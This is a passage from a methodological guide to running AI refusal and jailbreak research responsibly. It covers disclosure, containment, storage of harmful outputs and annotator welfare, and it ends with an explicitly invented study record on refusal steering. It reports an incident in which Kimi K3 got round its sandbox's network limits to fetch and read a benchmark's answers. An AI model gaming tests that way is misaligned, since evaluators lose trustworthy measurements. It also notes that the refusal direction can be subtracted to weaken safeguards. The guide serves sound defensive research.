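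This process sometimes favoured disclosure. Child-safety experts said that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, so the team expects to publish them in future. It will do so only with margins of error, which the present benchmark can't adequately provide because each hazard has only 24 original prompts and the evaluator still makes too many mistakes. Requiring margins of error is sensible for smaller studies too, since a wrong result about a sensitive subject can mislead defenders and attract attackers.

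The restrictions make the results harder for outsiders to interpret. Across the eight models, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Those three may have been robust, failed to understand the reworded prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The evaluator may also have made mistakes. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without the prompts and responses. So far, one of the consortium's member organisations has reviewed the attacks under the controlled access. That review is useful, but not fully independent.

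Smaller projects have made different choices about what to release. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and two of the five test objectives, but released the evaluation code, conversation logs, scores and the judges' reasoning. Other researchers can check whether the judges scored sensibly, but they can't repeat the attacks or tell how demanding they were, which matters in a study of only 15 conversations. In *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, Schwarz (2025) shares scoring rules and abstract versions of the prompts. A second team could build similar tests from these, but if its results differed, it wouldn't know whether the models or the wording was the cause.

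Withholding one item does little good if another reveals it. A response often repeats the request it answers, so a team that keeps its prompts private has to check its logs for them too. It should also check whether any model or program it releases could regenerate the withheld prompts.

Controlled access needs someone to run it. The paper should say who can apply, who decides, what applicants must agree to and how long a decision should take. A research group may dissolve when its funding ends, so it is better for an institution to handle requests in the long term than a student. If nobody can do this, the team should say that the material is unavailable rather than promise it "on request".

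The case for releasing an altered model is strongest when other researchers need that exact model to test a defence. Even then, the team that altered it can often run the tests for them and send back the scores.

### Handling outputs and altered models

Schwarz did not run or compile anything the models generated, or connect it to other systems. This is a good default for refusal research, because a steered model may write working malicious code in response to a test prompt. A judge can usually label the response without anyone running the code.

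The team should take similar care with stored responses by encrypting them, limiting who can open them and keeping them out of shared folders that copy files automatically. It should also consider where to run the judge, because sending harmful responses to a hosted model gives another company a copy, which it may keep. A judge on the team's own machine avoids this but may be less accurate, so the team has to weigh privacy against measurement error.

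A team that deletes its responses on publication day can never score them again, and MLCommons keeps its full evidence so that auditors can settle disputes. But harmful text left on a forgotten drive has no scientific value. A reasonable compromise is to delete the harmful responses and their backups on a date set in advance, and keep the labels. Depending on the country, some text may be illegal to possess even temporarily. A small study of refusal can usually leave out child sexual exploitation, because it can answer the same question with other categories.

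Researchers should label an altered model clearly and store it privately, apart from the original, so that nobody uses or uploads it by mistake. If the model can use tools, they also need to isolate it from outside networks. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) describes how isolation can fail. A testing firm was evaluating Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in an environment that blocked most of the web but allowed a few sites, including GitHub, so that it could install software. The model downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers.

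The restrictions worked as the firm had configured them, so checking the settings might not have revealed the problem. A team should try to reach outside sites from inside the environment before the experiment, and check the network records afterwards. A model that only writes text carries less of this risk, and a leak is more likely to come from a person copying its weights to the wrong place.

### People who read the outputs

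To check a judge, people have to read some of the responses, which may include threats, abuse or encouragement to self-harm. The reading can be repetitive and disturbing, and junior researchers may find it hard to say no to this work. Happe and Cito recommend involving an ethics board whenever an evaluation involves people, even with their consent. A team should not assume that its own members are exempt.

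Careful sampling reduces how much people have to read. If a judge is wrong about 5% of the time, checking 200 randomly chosen responses estimates its error rate to within about three percentage points, at 95% confidence. Checking 800 narrows the margin to about 1.5 points. The extra 600 responses may be worth reading for a major benchmark, but a small study can often accept the wider margin.

The team can also limit what people read to what the question requires. Responses to XSTest's safe prompts are enough to check how well a judge identifies over-refusal, and most of them will be harmless. For harmful responses, readers should know the subject before they open the text, be able to skip it without giving a reason, and stop once they have seen enough to assign a label. Short sessions and a colleague to talk to are easy precautions. The team should record how many responses people skipped,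 because if they skipped the worst ones, the judge's measured error rate may not apply to those.

### A completed record

The following record describes an invented study with invented numbers. The team adds a refusal direction to a small open-weight model and uses XSTest to measure the effect on its responses to safe and unsafe prompts.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether steering makes the model refuse more unsafe requests, and how many more safe requests it then refuses. |
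| Model | A chat model with 3 billion parameters, release 1.2, uncompressed, from the developer's own page. An attached file gives the version identifier, download date, chat template and token-selection method. The licence permits alteration and published tests. |
| Prompts | Published harmful and harmless prompts to estimate the direction, and a separate group to choose the strength. The team kept near-copies in the same group. It used XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts only for the final test. |
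| System prompt | None in the main test; the developer's default in a second test. |
| Unsafe prompts | Refusals rose from 164 to 184 of 200, an increase of 10 points (95% interval 5 to 15). Steering turned 23 answers into refusals and 3 refusals into answers. |
| Safe prompts | Refusals, including partial ones, rose from 20 to 45 of 250, an increase of 10 points (95% interval 6 to 14). Steering turned 27 answers into refusals and 2 refusals into answers. |
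| Further tests | Refusals of newly written safe prompts rose from 4 to 9 of 50. With the default system prompt, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 35 to 65 of 250. |
| Controls | Five random directions and five from shuffled labels, all the same length as the real one. None changed either refusal rate by more than 2 points. |
| Judge | A language model on the team's own machine; the attached file gives its version and instructions. Two people labelled 200 responses without knowing which were steered. The judge was wrong on 4 of 100 unsteered responses and 5 of 100 steered ones. |
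| Side effects | Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 61% to 58%. General knowledge did not change. |
| Failed runs | The team rejected one strength that had no effect and another that produced repeated words. It repeated one run after a computer fault. |
| Risks | Someone could subtract the direction to weaken refusal. If a developer adopted the method, people with harmless requests would bear the cost. Both risks would grow with a more capable or widely used model. |
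| Review | A colleague outside the project and the university's ethics board reviewed the plan before the work began. On the colleague's advice, the team dropped an ablation test that the study did not need. |
| Decision | The team went ahead because altered copies of this model were already public and developers need evidence about over-refusal. |
| Notice | The team sent the developer a draft 60 days before publication. The developer confirmed the chat template and planned no change to the released weights. |
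| Release | Public: results, labels for each prompt, scoring rules and evaluation code. Through the university's data office: the direction, the steering code and responses to unsafe prompts. The team will not release a steered model. |
| Storage | Encrypted, with access for three people. The team will delete responses to unsafe prompts after two years and keep the labels. |
| Readers | Both labellers volunteered, could skip any response and read no more than 50 a day. They skipped none. |
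| Conclusion | Steering multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.5 for safe and unsafe prompts alike. The model became readier to refuse but no better at telling them apart, so the team does not recommend this version as a safeguard. |
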